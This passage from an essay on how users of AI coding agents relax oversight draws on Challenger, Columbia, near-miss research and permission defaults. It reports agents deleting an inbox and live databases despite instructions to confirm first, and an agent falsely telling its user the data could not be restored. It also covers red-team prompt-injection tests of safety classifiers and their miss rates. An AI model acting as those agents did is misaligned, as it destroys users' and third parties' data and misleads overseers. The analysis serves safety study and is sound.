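One person can still go through a version of Vaughan's sequence. For example, a user might expect an agent to change files only in the project folder. Then the agent edits a settings file elsewhere on the machine, and everything still works. The user looks into it, decides the edit was sensible and stops worrying about such edits. Two months later the agent changes the machine's settings for connecting to the company's network, and the user lets it pass because the agent "often does that". The user has compared the new edit with the last one they accepted, when they should have compared it with their original expectation.

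Researchers could find out how common this is by asking new users to write down what their agent must never do, then showing them their lists three months later with a log of what it did. Users who were surprised by their earlier answers would be more likely to have drifted than users who could explain why they had changed their minds.

### How a standard can become collective

Agent users don't always decide alone. A software team might store the agent's settings with the project's code, so that everyone who joins gets the same allow-rules. The person who wrote a rule may have known that it was safe only on a test machine with no real data. A colleague who joins a year later has no reason to question a rule that the whole team uses. If the team then starts working with customer records, it will be using permissions that it would once have refused, without anyone having knowingly taken a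 new risk.

As at NASA, people here rely on a judgment someone else has already made, and the conclusion outlasts the reasons for it. Participants in NASA's top reviews relied on the engineers' analysis, and the new colleague relies on whoever wrote the rule.

Workplace customs could have the same effect without a settings file. The LessWrong forum essay *normalization of deviance* gives the example of a boss who tells a worker to do one thing but expects them to copy their coworkers, who all do another. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes how practices that everyone at a software company considers normal can horrify outsiders. These are anecdotes and don't concern agents, but a new developer could similarly read a policy that requires permission prompts and then watch every colleague turn them off.

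Public advice might spread norms more widely. If a popular tutorial begins by telling readers to switch off approval prompts, beginners may assume this is the normal way to use the product. Vendors can have even more influence because they choose the defaults. OpenClaw's developers chose to run commands without approval prompts, so its users could accept this without making a decision. A change of default isn't necessarily drift, though. Anthropic tested its automated review on dangerous commands before making it standard, so it had some evidence about the harm that prompts are supposed to prevent.

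How much any of this affects users is uncertain. Anthropic's counts of allow-rules show how many people have one, but not whether they wrote it, copied it from a tutorial or inherited it from a team. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described pressure to keep up with others, but this was pressure to adopt agents, not necessarily to drop safeguards. Wu and colleagues found that some developers were more permissive than others, which could reflect either personality or workplace.

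If norms spread within teams, a developer who changes jobs should gradually adopt the new team's settings, and developers on the same team should resemble one another more than they resemble developers who do similar work elsewhere. Researchers would have to check that this resemblance doesn't simply come from teams hiring people with similar habits. They could also randomly give new users either narrow or broad example rules, then see which rules were still in place six months later and how many colleagues had copied them.

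### Telling drift from learning

Relaxing a rule after good experience is often correct. A manager who reads every email a new employee sends should probably stop after a few months. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with about 60,000 parts, and Vaughan notes that many of them behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Stopping the next launch after any anomaly would have grounded the shuttle permanently. NASA staff could still refuse a launch, and the agency did stop flights for problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

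Hindsight also makes relaxing a rule look more dangerous than it is. Governments don't appoint commissions to study rules that an organisation relaxed without harm. Vaughan found that 15 working engineers took part in the debate on the night before the Challenger launch, but the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. Someone who studies only disasters, and hears mostly from those who predicted them, could conclude that relaxing a rule always leads to disaster.

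A fair test therefore has to work before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who wants to relax a rule can ask whether their evidence concerns the harm the rule is meant to prevent, whether they have recorded what has gone wrong so far, and whether they decided in advance what would make them stop.

#### Evidence about the right harm

NASA's laboratory test showed how much damage a ring could take and still seal, but it didn't test whether a cold ring would seal at all. In 1985, Thiokol measured whether a squeezed ring could stay in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring kept contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C). According to the Commission, several senior NASA officials didn't know of Thiokol's concern about the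 cold.

Agent users can easily collect evidence about the wrong harm too. Suppose a user requires approval before the agent installs any software, because a malicious package could steal passwords. After 200 installations without a problem, the user drops the rule. Those installations show that the agent picks packages that work, but a malicious package might also work while it copies the passwords.

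A company could get better evidence by planting harmless imitation attacks, which would show how the agent behaves during an attack, as days without one cannot. Even if the agent ignored all 20 hidden instructions in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14% per attempt, and that bound would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

#### A record of anomalies

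NASA didn't enter the first O-ring erosion into its problem tracking system, and later it tended to track only damage outside the range of earlier flights, so each accepted anomaly made the next one less likely to attract attention. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that he had recommended it "because I was asked to do it". On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, an entry marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake. Because of it, the launch constraint didn't come up as an open issue in Challenger's review.

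A useful record also includes the times when nothing went wrong. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all 4 at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The Commission already knew to look at temperature, so that figure slightly overstates how obvious the pattern would have been at the time.

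An agent user could keep a short log in a text file. Each entry could give the date, what the agent did, what the user expected, and whether any harm followed. The log should include harmless surprises, which people forget most easily, and a rough estimate of how often the agent does similar work without surprises. Before relaxing a rule, the user can then compare the whole log with the original rule instead of with what happened last week.

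#### A stopping point

A limit set in advance is harder to adjust to fit whatever happens. NASA had a limit in its calculated maximum of 90 thousandths, which a more recent calculation had lowered to 70. When the April 1985 flight reached 171, the launch constraint gave NASA a formal reason to stop. But Mulloy could waive the constraint himself, and the Commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger. It found no mention of either the constraint or the waivers in the briefing documents for any flight readiness review.

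A stopping point therefore works better if someone else has to agree to waive it. A team could require a second person's approval and a written reason that doesn't rely on the last waiver. A lone user can talk themselves out of a limit, so a technical restriction such as a sandbox may be more dependable than a personal promise.

A user might read every change an agent makes in one folder for 60 days, find four unwanted edits, and undo all of them from a backup. The user then lets the agent edit that folder without asking, having decided beforehand to return to prompts if they ever find an edit they can't undo. Relaxing oversight in this way is justified even if an accident happens the next day, because the user tested the permission they are granting and limited the damage it could do. If the same user switched to bypass mode because of those 60 days, they would be relying on evidence about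 edits to accept the risk of leaked passwords, unwanted emails and damage to other people's systems.

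## What near misses and reported accidents do to users' judgment

A user who never has a serious accident may still see their agent come close to one, or read about someone else's. A near miss is an event that could well have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying a project, but the folder holds only temporary files. The user may be alarmed that the agent can make this mistake, but also reassured because it did no harm.

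If automated review stops an agent from deleting a folder, or the user restores a deleted folder from a backup, the user has some evidence that the same safeguard will help next time. They have no such evidence after a near miss in which the deleted folder happened to be unimportant.

### The lucky manager and the Mars rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both much higher than the manager who failed.

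Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described the story in a 2011 article for Harvard Business Review. The manager, who was in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft, made the same decisions in both versions, including skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw when time was short. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft could still send its data because of where the sun happened to be. In the failure version, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

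Users who check only whether an agent's finished product works would rate a session in which the agent nearly erased something important as highly as one in which it did everything properly.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had people operate a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to drive it. Everyone saw the same data on how often storms damaged the wheels, and some also read about near misses in which the rover had survived earlier storms. According to the Harvard Business Review article, driving through a severe sandstorm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. When such a storm was forecast, about three-quarters of those who had read about the near misses chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who hadn't.

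Part of this difference could be reasonable, because surviving a storm is some evidence that the rover is tougher than the data suggest. Suppose someone takes the 40% to mean that four out of ten storms broke a wheel, and then learns that the rover has survived three more. Their estimate falls to 4 in 13, or about 31%. A few people might drive at 31% and not at 40%, but such a small change probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

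Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. They suggest that the feeling of risk comes from association, while an estimate of probability comes from applying rules. If agent users behave the same way, they might give a researcher the same odds of an accident before and after a near miss, even if they have since switched to bypass mode.

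### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA also had near misses. Foam insulation kept breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, which carried the crew, although NASA's design requirements prohibited such debris. In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The official investigation found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images.

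The foam that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia came from a ramp near the front of its fuel tank. Foam had come off that ramp on at least six earlier flights, including one in October 2002 when a piece damaged part of a booster rocket. NASA launched two more shuttles without fixing the ramp, and Columbia was the second. By then, NASA's managers had come to see foam damage mainly as something to repair between flights.

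Six safe returns were weak evidence that the seventh would be safe. If each loss of foam from the ramp had the same chance of destroying a shuttle, six harmless losses would still be consistent with a chance of up to 39%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. NASA also had little idea what a direct hit on the front edge of a wing would do. When investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel after the accident, the foam punched a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) wide.

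### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

People can see the same near miss as proof that a system is tough or that it is fragile. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss seen the first way resilient and one seen the second way vulnerable. If an agent deletes a folder of temporary files, a user who thinks "nothing important was in there" sees a resilient near miss, while one who thinks "my photos were in the next folder" sees a vulnerable one.

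In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a past near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. They tested this with decisions about whether a household should evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to handle a hazard in deep-water oil drilling. The pattern held for people with different amounts of expertise.

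Professional knowledge of risk doesn't seem to do much to keep people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes an earlier study by the same three researchers, in which members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters chose how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss in the study bought less, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

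Even a frightening near miss may not make people more careful. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants facing a hurricane about an earlier near miss. Those who learned of one without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than either people who had no such information or people whose near miss had obvious bad consequences. The visible damage seems to have done more to remove the reassurance of a near miss than to make people more cautious.

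General optimism partly explained the result. People became more optimistic after a near miss without visible damage, and more optimistic people took fewer precautions. The near miss did not change their willingness to take risks. After an agent makes a harmless mistake, its user might similarly believe they are as cautious as ever, yet expect things to turn out well.

Agents leave few visible signs of damage. A fallen tree beside a house is hard to ignore, but erasing the wrong folder looks almost the same in a terminal as erasing the right one. If an agent opens a file of passwords while looking for something else and doesn't send it anywhere, the user may see no sign that this happened. Many near misses with agents will therefore seem like resilient near misses or go unnoticed.

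#### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Most of this work asks people to imagine a hazard, but evidence from real evacuations is less worrying. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The researchers found that having evacuated unnecessarily for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to heed the warning for Fran.

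*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, found that near misses can also go together with a stronger sense of danger about farm work. Of the 106 students who had a close call on a farm in the past year, 90.6% were in the group that perceived more risk to themselves in general, and 78.3% were in the higher group for livestock. Among the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury, 98.3% were in the higher group for every type of risk.

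The close call may not have made these students more fearful. Students who work on more dangerous farms should both have more close calls and see more risk. People who worry about accidents may also notice or remember close calls that others overlook. The survey measured how dangerous the work seemed to students, not whether they worked more safely.

Some people may be more inclined than others to find near misses reassuring. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency. The researchers began with 21 questions and 298 online respondents. An agent developer could give new users a similar questionnaire and see whether those who tend to find near misses reassuring widen the agent's access sooner after it makes a harmless mistake.

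### When a near miss should raise the estimate

Whether a near miss should alarm a user depends on what they already know. The daily risk of an accident is h × q, where h is the chance that the agent makes a dangerous mistake on a given day and q is the chance that a dangerous mistake ends in serious harm. A near miss is evidence that h is higher than the user thought and that q is lower.

The beta distributions from the calculation of clean records can represent both beliefs. Say the user's belief about h is worth *a* dangerous mistakes in *a* + *b* days, and their belief about q is worth *c* bad endings in *c* + *d* dangerous mistakes. If the next day brings one near miss, the estimated risk becomes

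(a + 1) / (a + b + 1) × c / (c + d + 1).

This estimate is higher than the one after an uneventful day whenever *a* is smaller than *c* + *d*. A near miss should therefore worry someone who has seen few dangerous mistakes but has a good idea of how they end, and reassure someone who has seen many but didn't know how they end.

| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dangerous mistakes | 1 in 100 days (a = 1, b = 99) | 1 in 50 days (a = 20, b = 980) |
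| Expected share that end in serious harm | 1 in 5 (c = 1, d = 4) | 1 in 10 (c = 0.1, d = 0.9) |
| Daily accident risk before the near miss | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Daily accident risk after it | About 1 in 300 | About 1 in 950 |

Both users started with the same risk and saw the same event, but one should now be more careful and the other less. Relaxing after a near miss is therefore not always irrational.

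The experienced user's conclusion that mistakes end well depends on the mistakes being alike. Twenty deletions of unimportant files are weak evidence of how a deletion in a customer database would end. A user can check a past mistake by imagining what would have happened if one incidental fact had been different, such as which folder the agent was in or whether the network was connected. If a small change would have led to disaster, it is very weak evidence that mistakes end well.

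### Computer users who became more careful

In a computer security experiment, near misses had the opposite effect from the one in the hurricane studies. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, varied whether people had a previous near miss to think about and whether the choices were described in terms of what they could gain or keep (a gain frame) or what they could lose (a loss frame). Under the gain frame, people with a near miss were significantly more likely to choose the safer response.

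A second experiment used only the loss frame and had people recall a false alarm, a near miss or a "hit" in which they lost data. Those who recalled a hit were the most likely to choose safely, followed by those who recalled a near miss, then a false alarm. Everyone recalled one of these experiences, so the experiment can't show whether the near miss made people more or less careful than they would otherwise have been.

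The two lines of research may differ because people start with different knowledge. Like the experienced user in the calculation above, someone who lives on a hurricane coast already knows that hurricanes come, so they mostly learn from an escape how hurricanes turn out. Many computer users may be more like the new user, doubting that an attack will ever reach them, and they mainly learn from a near miss that one can.

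Wording is another possible reason. A story about nearly losing data describes a disaster that almost happened, whereas the rover had come through its storms unharmed. This difference doesn't explain why the frame mattered. A description of losses may already bring harm to mind, so a near miss adds little. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior (2020)*, a laboratory experiment with real payments, found that people behaved more securely after a warning about what they could lose than after one about what they could gain. None of these experiments tested the explanations against one another.

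The finding on false alarms may matter as much for agent users as the one on near misses. Nearly every permission prompt concerns a harmless action, so users could come to see prompts as false alarms. If a user then refuses a dangerous action just in time, they might remember it as another false alarm or as a near miss in which they almost lost a database.

### When an agent asks for data it does not need

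In their study of data sharing with an imaginary assistant, Wu and colleagues also looked at how people respond when an agent makes a mistake in front of them. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, and in 5 of them the agent mistakenly asked for something the task didn't require. For each item, participants could always share it, share it just this time, refuse just this time, or always refuse.

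| | Agent asked only for necessary data | Agent also asked for unnecessary data |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "always share" at least once | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| Chose "never share" at least once | 68.0% | 78.8% |

Wu and colleagues infer that some people become more cautious about automatic sharing when they notice a mistake. The fall in "always share" is weak evidence for this, because people had fewer chances to choose it if the right-hand column covers only the five questions with a mistake. Having fewer chances can't explain the rise in "never share", because it would have made that number fall too. But refusing an unnecessary item is the correct answer to that request, and doesn't show that people would be stricter with the next one.

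People refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary. Every question warned them that the agent might ask for too much. Real products don't normally give this warning, so their users may spot fewer unnecessary requests.

These mistakes also weren't accidents, since the assistant wasn't real and nobody in the study lost anything. To learn how a near miss affects access, researchers would have to let people use an agent for some time, have it make a mistake that could have done damage but doesn't, and compare the permissions they grant afterwards with those granted by people whose agent made no mistake. At least one real user, the practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* whose agent asked to delete the main disk, became stricter about deletions afterwards.

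### Three published accidents

Users can also learn from other people's accidents. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. She had given the agent control of her real inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and she believed the agent had lost her instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation to make room.

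Her clean record came from an easier task. In a screenshot she posted, the agent said it would follow a new rule in its memory and get approval first. That rule is the same kind of instruction as the one the agent had just lost, and it won't restrict the agent if it is lost too.

Two months later, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task. Rental companies had no access to their bookings and customer records during the 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

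PocketOS doesn't seem to have decided to let the agent delete its database. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had found an access key in an unrelated file. The company had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. The hosting service kept its backups in the same place as the database, so they were deleted too. The newest separate copy was three months old.

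Mallett quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it should have asked first. Users can easily mistake such a text for an explanation, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action. A user who wants to know what happened would learn more from a log of the commands the agent ran and the files it opened.

The investor Jason Lemkin reported that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app he was building, after he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. The best-documented change after this accident was therefore made by the vendor for all users, rather than by Lemkin to his own settings.

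All three agents had instructions to ask first or to leave things alone, but the instructions didn't stop them. The damage was limited because Yue reached her computer and the two companies' data turned out to be recoverable. These cases show that such instructions can fail, but not how often, because the news rarely covers agents that obey them.

### How much one story should change an estimate

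A story about an accident shows that the accident is possible, but readers can't judge how likely it is from the story alone, because it leaves out how many sessions ended without one.

Suppose 100,000 people use an agent every working day. If each user's risk of a serious accident is one in a million per day, they will have about 25 accidents in a year. If the risk is one in 1,000, they will have about 25,000. If each accident has a one in five chance of reaching the news, the chance of at least one story in the year is 99.6% at the lower risk and practically 100% at the higher one. Someone who reads a single story has learned almost nothing about which risk is right, although one is 1,000 times the other.

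An accident in a small group whose total use is known is better evidence of the accident rate than a news story. If ten colleagues have each used an agent for 60 days and one has had an accident, the group has had one accident in 600 days of use. The evidence is still thin, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one accident in 24,000 days to one in 108, but it rules out the extremes that the news story leaves open. This estimate is reliable only if the reader would have heard about the group even if nothing had gone wrong.

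A news story can still be worth acting on if it reveals a way for things to go wrong that the reader hadn't considered. Someone who assumed that an agent could use only the accounts they had connected should take the PocketOS case seriously, because the agent there used a key it found in a file. Searching their own project for such keys may take ten minutes, so it is worth doing even if they don't know how often this happens. A story can also correct a reader's estimate of the possible loss. The rental companies that lost their bookings for 30 hours had not chosen to use the agent, so a reader who had counted only their own files may need to count other people's too.

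Factual errors in accident reports can also mislead users about which agents are risky. Mallett says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor was another company's product running Anthropic's model. A reader who believed Mallett might blame the wrong part of the system, and decide that the story applied to every Anthropic product or to none of the other agents they use.

### "They had no backup"

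Readers of accident reports can nearly always find something the victim did wrong. They might say that PocketOS should have had better backups, that Yue should have started with fewer emails, or that Lemkin should have kept his live data out of the agent's reach. These criticisms are all true, and each may give readers a good reason to think they would have lost less themselves.

However, a backup only reduces the loss from a deletion, so a user who has one would be wrong to conclude that the agent is less likely to delete things. The user is right to accept a higher risk of deletion, though. In the earlier break-even example, a backup that cut the loss from $5,000 to $200 would let the user break even with an accident every 10 days instead of every 250.

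A reason for dismissing an accident also has to be true of the person dismissing it. PocketOS had backups, but no recent ones stored separately, and the company may not have known this until it needed them. Someone who dismisses the story because they have a backup can test it by restoring a file. If they dismiss Yue's accident because they would have noticed in time, they can check whether they can stop their agent from a phone.

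Hindsight makes it easier for people who read about an accident to find excuses for thinking it wouldn't have happened to them. They know which weakness mattered and can compare themselves with the victim on that point alone, even though the victim's setup may have looked no worse than theirs beforehand. It would be fairer to show readers several users' setups, including the victim's, without saying who had the accident, and ask them to pick the riskiest. If they can't pick out the victim, they have little reason to think they are safer.

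A recovered loss may be particularly easy to dismiss. Readers who remember that PocketOS got its data back could see the case as a disaster that did not happen, while those who remember Crane's first statement, that three months of reservations were gone, could see it as one that nearly ended the business. Dillon points out that nobody has established which interpretation people adopt when they share their experiences of different near misses. Agent users often share such experiences on forums, where some replies to an accident may come from frightened readers and others from people explaining how they would have avoided it.

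A researcher could measure how an excuse to dismiss an accident affects agent users by giving each user one of two versions of an article about it. Only the first version would mention that the victim had no recent backup. Among users who have a backup, those who read the first version should worry less about deletion than those who read the second. If the same is true among users without a backup, they are dismissing the accident for a reason that doesn't apply to them.

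### Whether people change their settings

Anthropic's usage figures give only a rough hint of how publicity about accidents affects users. The share of active Claude Code users with an allow-rule was still growing in June 2026, about six weeks after the PocketOS story. But old rules persist, so this growth doesn't show that users were as willing as before to write new ones. PocketOS was also using a different product, and many Claude Code users may never have heard the story.

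The share of new sessions that start in bypass mode would be a better measure, because users make that choice repeatedly. A company could plot this share daily for the month before and the month after a widely reported accident, following the same users throughout. The company would also need a comparison group, such as users in countries where the story got little coverage, in case a new model or feature came out in the same week.

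If use of bypass mode fell and then recovered within a month, the company would still have to work out why. People who buy flood or earthquake insurance after a disaster often let it lapse in quiet years. They may be forgetting the danger, or they may have overreacted at first and be returning to a sensible level of cover. A person's caution after a rare loss can also rise and fall without any new information, as in experiments on the wavy recency effect.

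Researchers could look at which permissions people restore after an accident to tell whether they have fixed the problem or forgotten about it. After reading the PocketOS story, one user might move their access keys out of the agent's reach before going back to bypass mode, which fixes the problem in the story. Another might switch to permission prompts for two weeks and then switch back with the same keys in the same files, and would face the same risk as before the accident.

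## Which default settings the evidence supports

Users rarely have good evidence of how risky their agent is, and a near miss or a news story may mislead them. Many will keep the agent's default settings. The developer therefore chooses the permissions for these users, and that choice also affects people whose data they hold.

### Why defaults matter

A default is the option that applies unless a person picks another. Organ donation is the usual example. Registration rates are in the high nineties in countries that register everyone who doesn't object, and far lower in countries where people have to opt in.

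*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in choices, covering 73,675 people. When the choice was a simple yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. That average is a poor guide to what any one default will do, because the effect varied widely. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

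People may stay with a default because they take it as a recommendation, because it feels like the status quo, or because switching takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to give people each of these reasons. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

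All three could apply to agents. A user may assume that the developer knows the agent best and has chosen a safe setting, whether or not the developer tested it. Some settings can also take more effort to switch to than others. In Claude Code, a user can move between most modes with a keyboard shortcut, but has to enable bypass mode when starting the session.

Defaults seem to matter most when people choose quickly. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), the default had little or no influence when people had more time to decide. Someone who installs an agent to finish a job that afternoon probably won't study its permission settings.

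But a permission setting differs from a donor form, because every approval prompt interrupts the user, who can change the setting at any time. When these prompts were still Claude Code's default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Inertia is probably much more likely to keep people in a comfortable default than in one that keeps interrupting them.

### What the main products do by default

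Anthropic introduced automated review in March 2026 as an optional preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command. On 14 August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual paid plans and its Team plan. In October it announced that most other Claude apps would do the same on those plans a week later. By late November, automated review was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

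Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law are an exception and still start with permission prompts. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Two other coding agents have different defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's defaults, and Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the Cursor code editor's.

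| Product | What runs without a check | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Read-only actions and most edits in the working folder | A classifier |
| Codex | Edits and commands in a sandbox limited to the project, with no network access | The user |
| Cursor | Calls on a list the user has approved, and shell commands that can run in a sandbox | A classifier, then the user if the agent still wants to go ahead after a block |

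Codex also has an automated reviewer, but the user has to turn it on. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions from around September 2026, still advises people to begin with "Ask for approval". Cursor, by contrast, stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026, and a week later it made automated review the recommended default.

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code no longer ask about every action by default. Codex and Cursor rely first on a sandbox, which limits the damage even if the reviewer is wrong. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but it is a separate setting that users can combine with automated review.

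### The evidence for automated review

Anthropic's main evidence is the experiment in which its classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers refused 13.6%. The company also published a comparison of real sessions and the results of two outside tests.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

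These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm was across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manually approved sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatically reviewed ones. Serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automated ones, which would reverse the order. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

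Users also chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, the manual group contains more of the work in which an agent can do serious harm, and some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would come from the type of work rather than the type of review.

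Another bias may work in the opposite direction, making automated review look worse than it is. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If automatically reviewed sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and a comparison by session doesn't adjust for that.

The comparison is therefore encouraging but can't show that automated review caused the lower rate. Anthropic could have found out by switching randomly chosen accounts in August and the rest a month later. Graders would then have checked a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, and counted serious harms per hour of the agent's work.

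#### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. When Apollo tested the classifier again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the share of all attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

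That total mixes attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it hadn't, so it could overstate the improvement. On the unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of these too, it would now miss about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, at least from the same testers.

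The test can't show that automated review is better than manual approval, because nobody asked people to judge the same attacks. The 7% miss rate also doesn't predict the rate in everyday use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only about once in 1,100 attempts, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models resist prompt injection than that automated review prevents it.

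Repeating a scenario ten times is also less informative than testing ten different ones. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one observation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

The Codex results are better evidence of what an automated reviewer adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with automated review, a reduction of about 69%. The testers used their own browser connection instead of either company's, and OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

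### Rules that users write in advance

A product could instead ask each user to set their own rules before the agent starts. In August 2026, Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

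One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions run and left the rest for the participant to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
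| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the second group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

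Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The evidence is clearest for private information. Both of the assistant's attempts to read it went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what would come up that day, but it postponed the decision, and they later approved about 70% of these requests.

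It isn't clear why people with rules approved more when prompted. Those most likely to refuse an action may have already chosen "never", so they weren't prompted about it. This can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes actions blocked by "never" rules. Writing rules may instead have made people feel already protected. To test this, a researcher could have a random half of participants write rules that have no effect, then show everyone the same prompts.

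Some people in the third group joined after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people recruited before then, the gap with per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

#### Why the results differ from the tester experiment

In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, and those with a model's help did no better. This result seems to contradict Anthropic's experiment, in which the classifier did far better than people.

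However, Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all 7 unrequested actions. The 53.9% therefore measures how people responded to prompts, not how well the model detected problems. If the product had blocked every action the model referred, it would have stopped all 7 unrequested actions, along with 3 of the 11 that the tasks required.

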